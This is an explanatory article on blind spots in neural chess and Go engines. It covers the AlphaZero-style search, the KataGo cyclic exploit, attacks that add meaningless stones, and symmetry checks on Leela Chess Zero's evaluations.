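# Blind spots in neural chess and Go engines beyond the cyclic-group exploit

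## How do AlphaZero-style engines choose moves, and what counts as a blind spot?

Chess and Go engines are programs that evaluate positions and choose moves. In 2017 the London company DeepMind published a design called AlphaZero. In this design, a neural network learns from games the program plays against itself, and a tree search uses the network to pick moves. The strongest public Go engines follow this design, as does one of the strongest chess engines. All of them play far better than the best humans, but they also make mistakes that an amateur can recognise. The best-known case is a trick in Go that captures a large ring-shaped group of stones. Researchers and players have also found engines blundering after someone adds a stone that changes nothing, evaluating a chess position and its mirror image differently, misreading chases across the Go board, and scoring drawn chess positions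 as nearly won.

### Learning from self-play

AlphaZero's network takes a board position and produces two outputs, a policy and a value (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). The policy gives every legal move a probability. The value estimates the result for the player to move, on a scale from -1 (loss) through 0 (draw) to 1 (win). Some engines instead use a scale from 0 to 1, where the value is the chance of winning.

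Training starts from random weights and the rules of the game. The program plays both sides, and before each move it runs a search of 800 simulations. One simulation is one pass of the search, which evaluates one more position; other papers call the same unit a node, a visit, a playout or a rollout. When the game ends, the training procedure adjusts the weights so as to make this quantity small:

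(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + a penalty on large weights

Here z is the final result of the game, v the network's value for the position, p(a) its policy probability for move a, and π(a) the share of the search's simulations that went to move a. The squared term pulls the value towards the results of self-play games, and the sum pulls the policy towards the moves that the search simulated most. The updated network guides the searches in the next games, and this cycle repeats through 44 million games of chess or 21 million of Go. The finished chess program lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion.

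Because of this procedure, the value estimates how the program's own games tend to end, which can differ from the result under best play. If one side wins a theoretically drawn endgame in a fifth of the program's games against itself and the rest are draws, a well-trained value for that side is 0.2. The network also learns only from positions that its own games reach. If both sides avoid a type of position, it rarely appears in the training data, and there is no outside opponent to force the program into it. AlphaZero's designers added random noise to the move probabilities at the start of each training search to widen the range of positions, but the program still played only against itself.

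### The engines

DeepMind never released AlphaZero, so most work on its weaknesses uses open-source programs with the same design. ELF OpenGo is Facebook's Go version, trained on 2,000 graphics processors for about two weeks. Leela Zero, also a Go engine, relies on volunteers who donate computing time (*Mobile Networks for Computer Go*, 2020). Most of the Go studies attack KataGo. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2020), by KataGo's creator, Wu, reports that KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo with about a fiftieth of the computation. Leela Chess Zero, or Lc0, plays chess and is a different program from Leela Zero. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) calls it the strongest neural chess engine available.

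KataGo's network is mainly convolutional and passes information between neighbouring points layer by layer, while the Lc0 network that Sandmann and colleagues studied is a transformer, which can link any two squares directly.

Stockfish, the fifth engine, instead uses alpha-beta search, which assumes that each side picks its best reply, carries the value of the best line up the tree, and cuts off branches that cannot affect the outcome. It examines far more positions than AlphaZero but does far less computation on each. In DeepMind's comparison, Stockfish searched 70 million positions a second and AlphaZero 80 thousand. The version that AlphaZero played scored positions with a formula that experts had built and tuned by hand. Since 2020, Stockfish has scored them with a small neural network, but it still uses alpha-beta search.

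### The tree search

An AlphaZero-style search builds a tree whose root is the current position. Each simulation follows moves from the root until it reaches a position not yet in the tree. The network evaluates that position once, and the search adds the value to the running average of every move along the path. The value's sign flips each turn because what is good for one player is equally bad for the other.

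At each position s on the way down, the search takes the move a with the highest total of

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N / (1 + N(s,a))

Q(s,a) is the average value of all simulations that have gone through move a, from the viewpoint of the player to move. P(s,a) is the prior, the policy probability that the network gave to a when it first evaluated s. N(s,a) is the number of simulations that have gone through a, and N is the total for all moves from s. The constant c sets the weight of the second term and is 1.1 in KataGo.

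The first term sends simulations to moves that have done well so far. The second adds a bonus for moves that the network's policy favours and the search has rarely tried. A move's bonus shrinks each time the search tries it and grows with √N while the search tries other moves. When the search ends, the engine plays the move that received the most simulations.

Silver and colleagues argue that averaging helps because a network's stray errors tend to cancel over a large part of the tree, whereas alpha-beta search carries the largest error to the root. This argument depends on the errors being unrelated. If the network misjudges one position because of some feature, and the next thousand positions in the tree share that feature, the average will contain the same error, and more simulations of the same kind will reinforce it.

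### A good move that the search neglects

The priors also cause trouble. A move that the search has never tried has no average value, so the program must assume one. Suppose c is 1.5 and, on the scale from -1 to 1, the favourite move has an average value of 0.2 while an untried move starts at -0.1. The untried move wins by force, but the network gives it a prior of only 0.1%.

For the untried move, N(s,a) is 0, so its total is -0.1 + 1.5 × 0.001 × √N. The favourite has received nearly all the simulations, so its bonus is close to zero and its total is near 0.2. The search therefore tries the other move only when 0.0015 × √N closes the 0.3 gap between them, which requires √N = 200, or N = 40,000. After the 800 simulations of an AlphaZero training search, the untried move's bonus is only 0.04.

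In general, a move gets its first simulation after about (gap ÷ (c × prior))² simulations, so a prior ten times smaller makes the wait a hundred times longer. With a prior of 1%, the same move would get its first simulation at about 400, and with a prior of 0.01%, at about four million.

If the network evaluates the position after the move as winning, the move's average rises above the favourite's and the search runs many more simulations on it. If the network wrongly returns -0.1 again, the bonus halves because the denominator is now 2, and the move doesn't get a second simulation until the search has run about 160,000. Wu noticed this problem in KataGo's training. Random noise would lead the search to try a good move, but a poor first evaluation would stop it from returning to that move, which would stay undiscovered. KataGo's training searches therefore force a minimum number of simulations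 on any first move that has received at least one.

The figure of 40,000 depends on settings that differ between programs. KataGo and Leela Zero give an untried move the value of its parent position, minus a deduction that grows as the moves already tried account for more of the prior probability. KataGo's deduction is at most 0.2 in the engine's own units, and with its c of 1.1, a move with a prior of 0.1% would first be tried after roughly 33,000 simulations. In *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020), an untried move counts as a loss, -1, which would raise the figure in the worked example to 640,000. *Chess AI* (2021) gives a version of AlphaZero's formula in which c rises slowly with the number of simulations; at a typical rate of growth, the move would first be tried at around 19,000. The starting value still matters in a very large search because, as *Modeling Strong and Human-Like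 Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) points out, the tree branches so fast that its deeper parts always contain many untried moves.

In practice, a bad prior usually delays a good move, and whether the delay matters depends on how long the engine has to search. *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) shows a Go position in which KataGo has still not found a decisive capture after 50 simulations because the move's prior is too small. Sandmann and colleagues found that, with enough search, Lc0 recovers the correct move on chess puzzles where that move loses out to another in its final policy.

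### Go in brief, and the cyclic exploit

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, normally 19 by 19. Stones never move. Stones of the same colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures an opposing group by filling its last liberty, and then takes the group off the board. Either player may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Under the scoring that most engines train on, each player gets a point for every intersection their stones occupy or surround. The surrounded intersections are called territory. The player who moved second also gets compensation, typically 7.5 points. Players may not make a move that repeats an earlier position of the whole board.

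Most of the fighting in Go is over whether a group will survive. A group is alive if the opponent cannot capture it, usually because it encloses two separate empty spaces that the opponent cannot fill at the same time. It is dead if nothing can save it. Human players normally agree at the end of the game which stones are dead and remove them without playing out the captures. The Tromp-Taylor rules, which computer Go commonly uses, count every stone still on the board, including dead ones.

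The cyclic exploit captures a group that the engine wrongly evaluates as safe. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program, called an adversary, to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. It learned to get KataGo to build a large group that closes into a loop, and then to capture that group. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 simulations a move and 72% of 50 games at ten million. It nevertheless loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the exploit from the game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. KataGo's developers have since trained it on such positions, with partial success. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially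 Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) built a new adversary that won 56% of games against a KataGo network from May 2024 at 65,536 simulations a move.

### Blind spots and hard positions

A blind spot is a recurring type of position that an engine misjudges even though its general strength suggests it should not. Errors alone are not enough to count as a blind spot. Wang and colleagues observe that every Go program must have weak spots, because Go is far too large for anyone to compute the best move in every position.

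Go players call brilliant, counterintuitive moves tesuji, and researchers have found tesuji problems in which an engine's prior for the best move is almost zero. Some call these blind spots too. Lan and colleagues treat them separately, with good reason, because even amateurs who know the answer find the engine's choice sensible. These positions are hard for everyone, whereas in the cyclic exploit the engine fails at something a much weaker player can do. Tseng and colleagues base a standard on this contrast, calling an engine "human robust" if nobody can induce it to make game-losing blunders that a human would not make. Amateurs easily learn to defend against the cyclic exploit, so KataGo has so far failed this standard.

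A blind spot must also recur, since one bad move may be an accident of a particular search. It has a description, such as a closed loop or a blocked pawn chain, that lets someone predict where the engine will fail next.

Any such claim should also state the search budget. Wang and colleagues judge KataGo without search to be about as strong as a top-100 European player, while Tseng and colleagues put the threshold for superhuman play at 64 simulations per move. An error at one simulation comes from the network alone, and even a modest search may correct it. If the error persists at ten million simulations, it is a fault of the whole engine in practical use.

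### Showing that a superhuman engine is wrong

When an engine is stronger than any human, a human who disagrees with it is usually wrong. Researchers have four ways to identify the engine's errors despite this difficulty.

Symmetries in the rules can reveal an engine's errors even when the right answer is unknown. Rotating a Go board by 90 degrees, or swapping the colours in a chess position and flipping the board to match, does not change the result under best play for the player to move. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) generalise this idea in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. They find inputs whose true answers must stand in a known relation, then look for outputs that violate it. If an engine's values for two symmetric positions differ by 0.6 on the scale from -1 to 1, at least one of them is off by 0.3 or more. The check does not show which one, and it misses the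 error if the engine gives both positions the same wrong value.

Exact solutions, where they exist, can identify an engine's errors. A chess tablebase, which programmers compute backwards from the final positions, gives the exact result of every position with up to six or seven pieces. A move that turns a tablebase win into a draw is certainly an error. A value estimate of 0.2 in a drawn endgame is not necessarily an error, because it may accurately predict the average result of the engine's own games. Go has no tablebase for the full board, but David Benson's algorithm can prove that certain groups will survive however many moves the opponent plays in a row.

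For an ordinary middlegame position, researchers can check an engine's move with a stronger engine, or with the same engine running far more simulations. This evidence is weaker because the checking engine may have the same blind spot. If both use the same network, the checking engine's search starts from the same tiny prior for the missed move and the same wrong values. Lan and colleagues, who use a Go engine with 800 simulations as their "examiner", acknowledge this risk. They reduce it by making the examiner consider the move that was best before they altered the position.

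A line of play that a human can check is often the most persuasive proof of an engine's error. When KataGo loses a ring of stones, the stones come off the board, so no one has to evaluate the position. This method works only when the line is short or forced enough for a person to follow, which limits it to gross errors, but those are the errors that count as blind spots.

### Constructed positions and forced ones

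An adversarial position is one that researchers searched for or constructed because the engine errs in it. It proves that the engine's judgement has a fault, but not that an opponent could exploit the fault in a game. Wang and colleagues make this objection to the perturbation study by Lan and colleagues, which adds one or two stones to positions from game records. KataGo's network receives the recent moves as part of its input, so the altered position comes with a history in which KataGo itself has just played a poor move. An opponent who could dictate KataGo's moves would have easier ways to win, such as making it resign.

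The objection limits what a constructed position shows, but such positions can still be informative because professionals and enthusiasts also use KataGo for analysis, and an analyst may set up any position. Lan and colleagues also object to Wang and colleagues' first adversary, which won by inducing KataGo to pass too early. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, this left KataGo behind on points, although human players would have awarded it the game. Wang and colleagues answer that KataGo lost under the rules its developers had trained it on. They have the better argument about the rules, but unlike the cyclic exploit, that win does not involve a misreading of the board that a human would recognise.

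Studies of constructed positions report the share of positions in which the engine fails, which depends heavily on how the researchers searched for them. Studies of positions that an adversary forces report a win rate, which depends on how long the adversary trained and how many simulations the engine ran. Fluri and colleagues also found contradictions in Lc0's evaluations without constructing positions or using an adversary, when they ran several of their checks on 400,000 positions from a database of chess games.

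## Can one or two meaningless stones make a Go engine blunder?

Some points on a Go board stop mattering well before the game ends. If White has firmly surrounded a corner, another stone of either colour inside it usually changes nothing. Lan and colleagues tested four engines by adding one or two such meaningless stones to positions from game records. They looked for positions that the engine answered correctly before the addition and badly wrong after it. When the engine's network played without search, they found such a position in almost every game. When KataGo ran 50 simulations, they found one in more than half of the games.

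The idea comes from image recognition, where changes too small for a person to notice can make a network mislabel a picture. The experiment is harder in Go because every change to the board is visible and a stone is either there or not, so an attacker can't shift the input by tiny amounts in whatever direction increases the error. People also can't reliably judge positions for an engine that plays better than they do, though they can label a picture correctly. Lan and colleagues therefore needed a definition of "nothing has changed" that a program could apply and a person could confirm.

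### When a stone changes nothing

The extra moves go at the end of the game record, so the engine receives them as the latest moves. In the two-stone attack, the player to move adds a stone, the opponent adds another, and the turn returns to the first player. In the one-stone attack, one player passes instead, so the board gains only one stone and the turn still returns to the first player.

A move is meaningless if it is worth no more than a pass. To test this, one side plays the extra move and the other side passes. The move counts as meaningless if the estimated chance of winning, on a scale from 0 to 1, changes by at most 0.1 from the original position. In the two-stone attack, each stone must meet this condition by itself, and the estimate for the altered position as a whole must also stay within 0.1 of the original.

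For Go, Lan and colleagues added a restriction so that people could check the stones quickly. KataGo's network predicts who will own each point, from -1 for White to 1 for Black. The attack may only place stones where this prediction is above 0.8 or below -0.8, which means territory that one side already holds.

### The examiner and its hint

A chess position and its mirror image are equal by the rules, but no rule guarantees that a wasted stone in Go is harmless. Someone has to judge. Lan and colleagues gave this job to an "examiner", KataGo with a 40-block network and 800 simulations. (A block is a group of layers, and 40 was large for a Go network at the time.)

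The examiner could share the tested engine's errors, so Lan and colleagues gave it a hint, namely the move it preferred before they added the stones. The examiner evaluates the altered position twice, once in the usual way and once by playing the hinted move and evaluating what follows, and keeps the better result:

V(s′) = the larger of V(s′) and 1 − V(s′ after the hinted move)

Here s′ is the altered position and V is the examiner's value. The formula uses subtraction because the opponent moves next after the hinted move. If the extra stones make the examiner overlook a winning capture, the hint makes it evaluate that capture. If the examiner also misjudges the position after the capture, its value for s′ drops and the two positions no longer count as equal, so the attack discards the case and misses an error instead of reporting a false one.

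The attack then searches for two kinds of failure. In a value attack, the tested engine's value must be within 0.15 of the examiner's in the original position and at least 0.5 away from it in the altered one. In a policy attack, the engine's chosen move must lose at most 0.15 in value in the original position, by the examiner's estimate, and at least 0.5 in the altered one. The move chosen in the original position must also still be good in the altered one, and the move chosen in the altered position must be bad in the original, so that a person can compare the same two moves on both boards.

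Lan and colleagues also ran stricter versions in which the error had to reach 0.7 or, in one test, 0.9. An error of 0.5 might cut an engine's chance of winning from 75% to 25%, while an error of 0.9 turns a nearly certain win into a nearly certain loss.

### Searching a game from the end

Since one mistake can lose a game, the attack succeeds on a game if it finds a single altered position that makes the engine blunder. A game has roughly 300 positions with about 150 legal moves each, so testing every move with an 800-simulation examiner would take 36 million network evaluations just to find the meaningless ones. Even after all the restrictions, an average game leaves about 600,000 altered positions to try.

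Lan and colleagues save some of this work by starting at the final position and moving backwards. A stone that would gain something late in the game would very probably have gained something earlier, when the same point was also open. The algorithm records each move that mattered and predicts that it will matter in all earlier positions. It checks this with a quick evaluation and runs the full search only if the result contradicts the prediction. Lan and colleagues prove that the shortcut is valid under assumptions they expect to hold in most positions, such as that an extra stone never hurts its owner.

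The larger saving comes from a short inequality. Suppose the attack requires an error of 0.5. The engine's value v(s′) must then lie at least 0.5 from the examiner's value V(s′), which in turn must lie within 0.1 of the examiner's value V(s) for the original position. It follows that

|v(s′) − V(s)| ≥ |v(s′) − V(s′)| − |V(s) − V(s′)| ≥ 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4

The algorithm computes V(s) once at the start by evaluating the original position. One quick run of the tested network then gives v(s′). If the two values are less than 0.4 apart, the altered position cannot succeed, so the examiner doesn't need to search it. This removes more than 99% of the candidates. Against KataGo's network, a value attack took an average of 6,152 network runs per game but only 68 searches by the examiner, about an eightieth of the computation needed to try everything.

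### A capture that KataGo stops seeing

One example comes from a game that AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's predecessor to AlphaZero, played against itself. Black is to move and can kill a group of white stones by playing E1, the point in column E of the bottom row. KataGo finds the move with 50 simulations.

Lan and colleagues then add stones at B19, in the top left corner, and P1, on the bottom edge towards the right. Neither affects the capture at E1, which is still the best move. KataGo now plays E11, which rescues four black stones but gives up the white group and much more territory with it, and Black will probably lose. Amateurs can see that E1 is the right move, but KataGo's search fails to find it because the added stones have lowered the network's prior for E1.

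### Four networks without search

The main experiment used 99 games from five sources: AlphaGo Zero against itself, AlphaGo Zero against an earlier DeepMind engine called AlphaGo Master, Master against human champions, and the finals of two professional tournaments, the LG Cup and the Asian TV Cup. It targeted KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and CGI, which two of Lan's co-authors had helped develop. KataGo is by far the strongest of the four and beats Leela Zero in more than 99% of games when both run 800 simulations.

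The table gives the percentage of games in which the attack succeeded against each network without search. The first number in each cell is for one stone and the second is for up to two, because Lan and colleagues tried two stones only where one had failed.

| Network | Value error of 0.5 | Value error of 0.7 | Policy error of 0.5 | Policy error of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo | 99 / 100 | 86 / 94 | 70 / 92 | 55 / 82 |
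| Leela Zero | 90 / 98 | 70 / 84 | 92 / 97 | 75 / 93 |
| ELF OpenGo | 92 / 100 | 65 / 87 | 93 / 97 | 77 / 88 |
| CGI | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 87 / 96 | 75 / 89 |

Even at an error of 0.9, two stones were enough to break KataGo's value in 62% of games and its policy in 48%.

The robustness of an engine's value estimate did not follow its playing strength. Lan and colleagues rank Leela Zero's value estimate as the most robust, then ELF OpenGo's, then KataGo's, with CGI's far behind. They needed only about 40 tries per game to make CGI's value estimate fail. For the policy, they find that stronger engines are more robust. KataGo leads clearly, but the order of the other three is less clear. At an error of 0.7 with two stones, Leela Zero fails slightly more often than the two weaker engines.

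These percentages count games in which at least one of hundreds of thousands of altered positions fooled the network, so they are a poor measure of how often a stray stone does damage. Against KataGo's policy, at an error of 0.5, the attack examined about 128,000 altered positions per game and succeeded in 92% of games, or roughly once per 140,000 positions. A pointless stone placed at random will therefore almost never ruin KataGo's choice of move. Value errors were far more common, at about one in 6,000 positions.

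The restriction to settled territory also lowered the success rates. When Lan and colleagues lifted it, the two-stone policy attack on KataGo at an error of 0.7 succeeded in every game from the four sources they retested. With the restriction, it had succeeded in 80% to 100% of games, depending on the source.

The players' strength made little difference. Games by amateurs on the Fox server, an online Go platform, were about as easy to attack as professional games. The hardest to attack were the 60 games AlphaGo Master played against human champions, all of which it won. Lan and colleagues suspected that an engine has little chance to err in a one-sided game because the winner is obvious throughout. They checked this by generating games between KataGo's 40-block network at 800 simulations and its weaker 20-block network at various settings. When the weaker side had only five simulations,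 the one-stone policy attack failed in all 20 games. Success rates rose as the games became more even, which is when an engine most needs to choose the right move.

### Adding search

Attacking an engine that searches is much slower, so Lan and colleagues tested only KataGo here. They used the 19 games that AlphaGo Zero played against itself and required an error of 0.5. The table again gives percentages of games for one stone and for up to two. One simulation means the network alone, without search.

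| Simulations | Value attack | Policy attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 / 100 | 84 / 100 |
| 5 | 89 / 95 | 100 / 100 |
| 10 | 89 / 95 | 95 / 100 |
| 25 | 84 / 89 | 79 / 100 |
| 50 | 53 / 58 | 21 / 68 |

A tiny search doesn't help the policy and may hurt it. With five simulations, one stone was enough to cause a blunder in all 19 games, compared with 16 for the network alone. A search this short visits few moves beyond those the network already ranks highly, so if the network's top choice is wrong, the search makes the same mistake.

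The results change between 25 and 50 simulations, most of all for one stone, where the policy attack works in 15 games at 25 simulations but only 4 at 50. With the same gap and constant as in the earlier example of a neglected move, a search of 50 simulations will try a move only if its prior is at least about 3%, while a search of 800 needs a prior of only 0.7%. The larger search would probably find many of the moves that the added stones hide from the smaller one, provided the network evaluates them correctly when the search reaches them.

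The effect of search is clearer in the number of positions tried than in the percentage of games. For the value attack, Lan and colleagues needed about 1,000 altered positions per success against the network alone and about 130,000 against KataGo with 50 simulations, so search made value errors more than a hundred times rarer. For the policy attack, the number rose from about 18,000 to about 130,000, so policy errors became about seven times rarer. The attack still succeeded in most games because there were so many altered positions to try.

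These results come from only 19 games. At 50 simulations, the value attack succeeded in 11 of them (58%) and the policy attack in 13 (68%). A standard 95% confidence interval for 13 out of 19 runs from about 43% to 87%. Search at this level clearly leaves many games open to attack, but the exact share is uncertain, and a difference of two games is too small to show that either attack works better.

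### Can people see the mistakes?

Everything so far depends on the examiner's judgement. To check it, Lan and colleagues drew 100 examples at random from all their experiments and showed them to three amateurs: an experienced club player (2 kyu) and two strong players (3 dan and 5 dan).

The players first saw the original board and the added stones. In 90% of cases they soon agreed that the stones were meaningless. In the other 10%, they agreed only after discussion. In one of these cases, the added stone captures an opposing stone. The gain is too small to affect who wins, but proving that requires a full count of both sides' territory.

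The players then saw the engine's move before and after the change. They could confirm that the new move turned a win into a loss in 100% of cases when the network had played without search, but in only 70% when it had searched. Search removes the crudest blunders, and the remaining ones are harder to see. In one example, KataGo with 100 simulations leaves a group to die, but confirming that the group dies takes so much reading that the players could not easily do it.

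That 70% matters for whether these failures count as blind spots. If it also holds for the 13 games in which KataGo went wrong at 50 simulations, about nine of the 19 games contain a blunder that an amateur would recognise. In the others, KataGo may well be wrong, but about something an amateur would also find difficult. The players also saw the right move next to the wrong one, and recognising that E1 beats E11 is easier than finding E1. No beginners took part, although Lan and colleagues call the mistakes obvious even to beginners.

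The abstract of the NeurIPS version of Lan and colleagues' paper does not match the paper's results in two places. They write in the abstract that two stones make KataGo with 50 simulations play a losing move in 58% of the self-play games, but in their results 58% is the figure for wrong values and 68% is the figure for losing moves. They also write that 90% of the examples lead to an obviously inferior move, but in the body of the paper 90% is the share of added stones that the players quickly recognised as meaningless. The abstract therefore understates how often the policy attack works and, for engines that search, overstates how obvious the resulting mistakes are.

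### The last move as a clue

Go engines have better-known weaknesses, such as misreading ladders, but Lan and colleagues point out that those errors occur in ordinary positions. In these cases, the engine answered correctly before the one or two stones were added, so something about those stones must have caused the error.

Lan and colleagues concluded from their examples that the policy attack often works because the network relies too much on the last move played. In the game with the capture at E1, White's last real move was nearby at E3. The added stones come after it in the record, so the last move is now a pointless one far away. If the same stones are on the board but the record lists E3 last, KataGo's network finds E1 without any search.

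The rules give little reason for a network's output to depend on the order of moves. Go needs some history to enforce the ban on repeating positions, but who should win a fight depends on the stones on the board. In chess, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) reports that the current position contains all the information AlphaZero's network needs, but that adding a few earlier positions still makes it slightly stronger.

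In *Trying to understand AlphaZero and LC0*, a 2025 thread on a chess programming forum, Hoffmann asked why such networks receive past moves, and another member quoted Wu, KataGo's creator, on why they help. In self-play, a search much stronger than the bare network chose each recent move, so the record shows which moves a strong player just thought best. The network can predict the next move better by treating the play so far as good. During a search, the play so far is not all good in any line that contains a blunder. Wu argues that this does little harm, because the search only has to be accurate near the best line of play, where the moves really are good.

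An added stone breaks the assumption at the root, where the engine has to choose its move. Black's stone comes first in the altered record and White's second, so Black appears to have played at the edge of the board instead of E1, and White appears to have then chosen not to defend. Two strong players would both ignore E1 only if it wasn't worth much, so a network that relies on the record would underrate the move. This is an inference from Wu's account, and Lan and colleagues didn't test it, but it would explain why a stone with no effect on the fight can make the engine miss the winning move. In the one-stone attack, the record contains a pass, which players hardly ever make mid-game, so the history is at least as strange.

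Cooke (2018), a chess player, came across a similar dependence by accident. *How Leela uses history planes* reports that when his own program sent Lc0 only the current position, the engine, searching about 2,000 nodes, pushed a pawn and allowed a pin that cost its queen. When he ran the same network with the same settings in a standard chess interface, which also sent the earlier moves of the game, Lc0 found the pin and castled. This is only one position and an early network, but here too the engine's move changed with the history even though the position was the same.

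### Averaging over two histories

If the order of moves causes the error, showing the network a different order should help. Lan and colleagues tried this by having the latest two moves trade places with the two before them, so that an older move comes last. If the new order is legal, the engine evaluates both versions and averages the policies:

p_r(a|s) = (p(a|s) + p(a|s̄)) / 2

Here s̄ is the same position with the reordered record, and p_r is the more robust policy. If the network gives the winning capture 0.1% when a stray stone is last in the record and 80% when the opponent's real move is last, the average is about 40%, enough for the capture to become a leading candidate again.

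On the 19 self-play games, averaging cut the success rate of the one-stone policy attack against KataGo's network from 84% to 58%, and that of the two-stone attack from 100% to 89%. Both rates are lower than those against KataGo with 25 simulations, and averaging requires two network evaluations instead of 25.

Still, 89% is 17 games out of 19, and the remedy should have worked far better if reliance on the last move were the whole explanation. Some of the remaining failures may come from the stones themselves. Strong players rarely leave pointless stones deep inside settled territory, so few boards like this appear in the network's training data, whatever the order of the moves. The reordering is also crude, because it changes only the last four moves and keeps the pointless stones among them. Lan and colleagues report its effect only on the policy without search, so it is unclear whether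 the value errors have the same cause. They also suggest training engines on the positions that the attack finds.

### The same test in NoGo

To see whether the problem is specific to Go, Lan and colleagues repeated the experiment in 9-by-9 NoGo, a related game in which captures are illegal and a player with no legal move loses. NoGo has no human experts, so they instead used an older kind of program as the judge, a tree search without a neural network. It had lost all 1,000 games against the AlphaZero-style engine under test.

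Lan and colleagues attacked the NoGo engine's network without search and used the same engine with 800 simulations to check its moves. They dropped the territory restriction, which has no counterpart in NoGo. In 10 of 20 self-play games, they found an altered position in which the network made a losing move and the weak program could identify the move as a mistake.

The judge here is a program of fixed strength, so the result doesn't depend on human hindsight. The failure also appears in a different game with a different network, so an oddity in KataGo's training is unlikely to explain it. However, the NoGo tests didn't let the target use search, so they don't show whether a longer search would fix the errors.

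### Fifty simulations and no opponent

Lan and colleagues defend their choice of 50 simulations on the grounds that leading engines already play at a superhuman level with that many. Tseng and colleagues put the threshold for superhuman play by KataGo at a similar number, 64. But people who use KataGo for serious analysis can easily run thousands of simulations, and the attack's success rates were falling steeply when the experiment stopped. The example with 100 simulations shows that errors still occur above 50. Lan and colleagues give no success rate for any larger search, so their data don't show whether the attack would still work in one game in three at 800 simulations or in none.

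They also acknowledge that they cannot steer a game into the positions they found, since an opponent can't make KataGo waste a move. The cyclic exploit is much stronger evidence on both counts, because the adversary that Wang and colleagues trained wins real games, even against very large searches. The added stones matter more to analysts, because their engine may be given a misleading move history or none.

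Repeating the test with a current network and a few thousand simulations would settle much of this, but no one seems to have published such a repeat. In later work on KataGo's errors, Tseng and colleagues concentrate on the cyclic exploit, and Husna and Müller (2025) compare strong and weak KataGo networks, with and without search, on endgame puzzles that an exact solver can check. Meanwhile, the release notes in KataGo's *Various bugfixes for search and training* introduce a smaller, faster network design that roughly matches the 60-block networks that came after the 40-block one, and KataGo's *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026) adds experimental support for training transformers. It is unknown whether two stray stones can still make these newer networks miss a capture.

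## Does a chess engine judge equivalent positions equally?

Fluri and colleagues found that the chess engine Lc0 usually gave equivalent positions nearly the same value, but in a small share of cases the values differed so much that at least one had to be badly wrong. They used positions that the rules of chess make exactly equal in value, which anyone who knows the rules can confirm. This test is simpler than the one Lan and colleagues used for Go, which needed a stronger engine to show that a stray stone had misled the engine being tested.

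If an engine gives two equivalent positions different values, at least one value is wrong, even when nobody knows the right value, because it is the same for both positions. If the values are instead read as predictions of how the engine's own games tend to end, both could be accurate, since Lc0 may play a position better than its mirror image. But Lc0 would then be playing one of the two positions worse than it can, which is also an error.

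### The four checks

In the forced-move check, the player has only one legal move, for example because the king is in check and can move to only one square. Playing the move can't change the result under best play. Lc0 always gives values from the viewpoint of the player to move, so the value after the move should be the negative of the value before it.

The board-transformation check rotates or reflects the whole board. In most chess positions this changes the game, because pawns move in only one direction and castling requires the king and rook to be on their original squares. Without pawns or castling rights, a position and its seven rotations and reflections all have the same value. For each position, Fluri and colleagues recorded the largest difference they found between the engine's evaluations.

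Colour mirroring works for any position. It swaps White's and Black's arrangements of pieces, so the player to move faces the same problem with the other colour.

In the recommended-move check, Lc0 evaluates a position, plays the move it considers best, and evaluates the new position. A best move shouldn't change the expected result, so the two evaluations should be nearly equal. They can differ slightly because uncertainty shrinks as the game approaches its end. Fluri and colleagues estimate this difference at about 1/N, where N is the number of single moves left in the game. With 50 moves left, it is about 0.02, which is too small to count as a failure in any of their results.

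Three of the checks used 400,000 middlegame positions from master-level games in the Caissabase database. Each position came after move 15 and had at least ten pieces, including more than five besides kings and pawns. Pawnless positions are rare in such games, so the board transformations used 200,000 randomly generated ones. Each had eight pieces, with the same set of four for both players.

Lc0 ran 400 simulations per position, enough for superhuman play. Fluri and colleagues turned off the features that make its search vary from run to run, so chance could explain almost none of the differences in its evaluations. The Lc0 experiments together took the equivalent of 73.5 days on one graphics processor.

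### How often the values differed

The table gives the percentage of positions for which the difference in value exceeded each threshold.

| Check | Over 0.05 | Over 0.1 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 | Over 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformations | 20.2 | 6.1 | 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Recommended moves | 19.5 | 2.6 | 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Forced moves | 6.3 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.01 | under 0.01 |
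| Colour mirroring | 0.4 | 0.07 | 0.01 | under 0.01 | 0 |

A difference of 0.5 is a quarter of the scale. A win in chess counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0, so a value of 0.1 corresponds to an expected score of 55% and a value of 0.6 to 80%. That gap of 25 percentage points is enough to separate a roughly level position from one that is close to winning.

About 180 of the 200,000 pawnless boards (0.09%) had a gap that large. So did about 120 of the 400,000 positions with recommended moves (0.03%) and about 40 of those with forced moves (0.01%). Colour mirroring produced fewer than 40 such gaps and none above 0.75. In the most striking examples, rotating or reflecting the board changed the engine's estimate of the current player's winning chances by up to 69 percentage points.

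Language models do far worse on a similar test. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested six models on 500 pairs of rotated boards. No model gave the two boards in a pair evaluations within three pawns of each other for more than 10.6% of the pairs.

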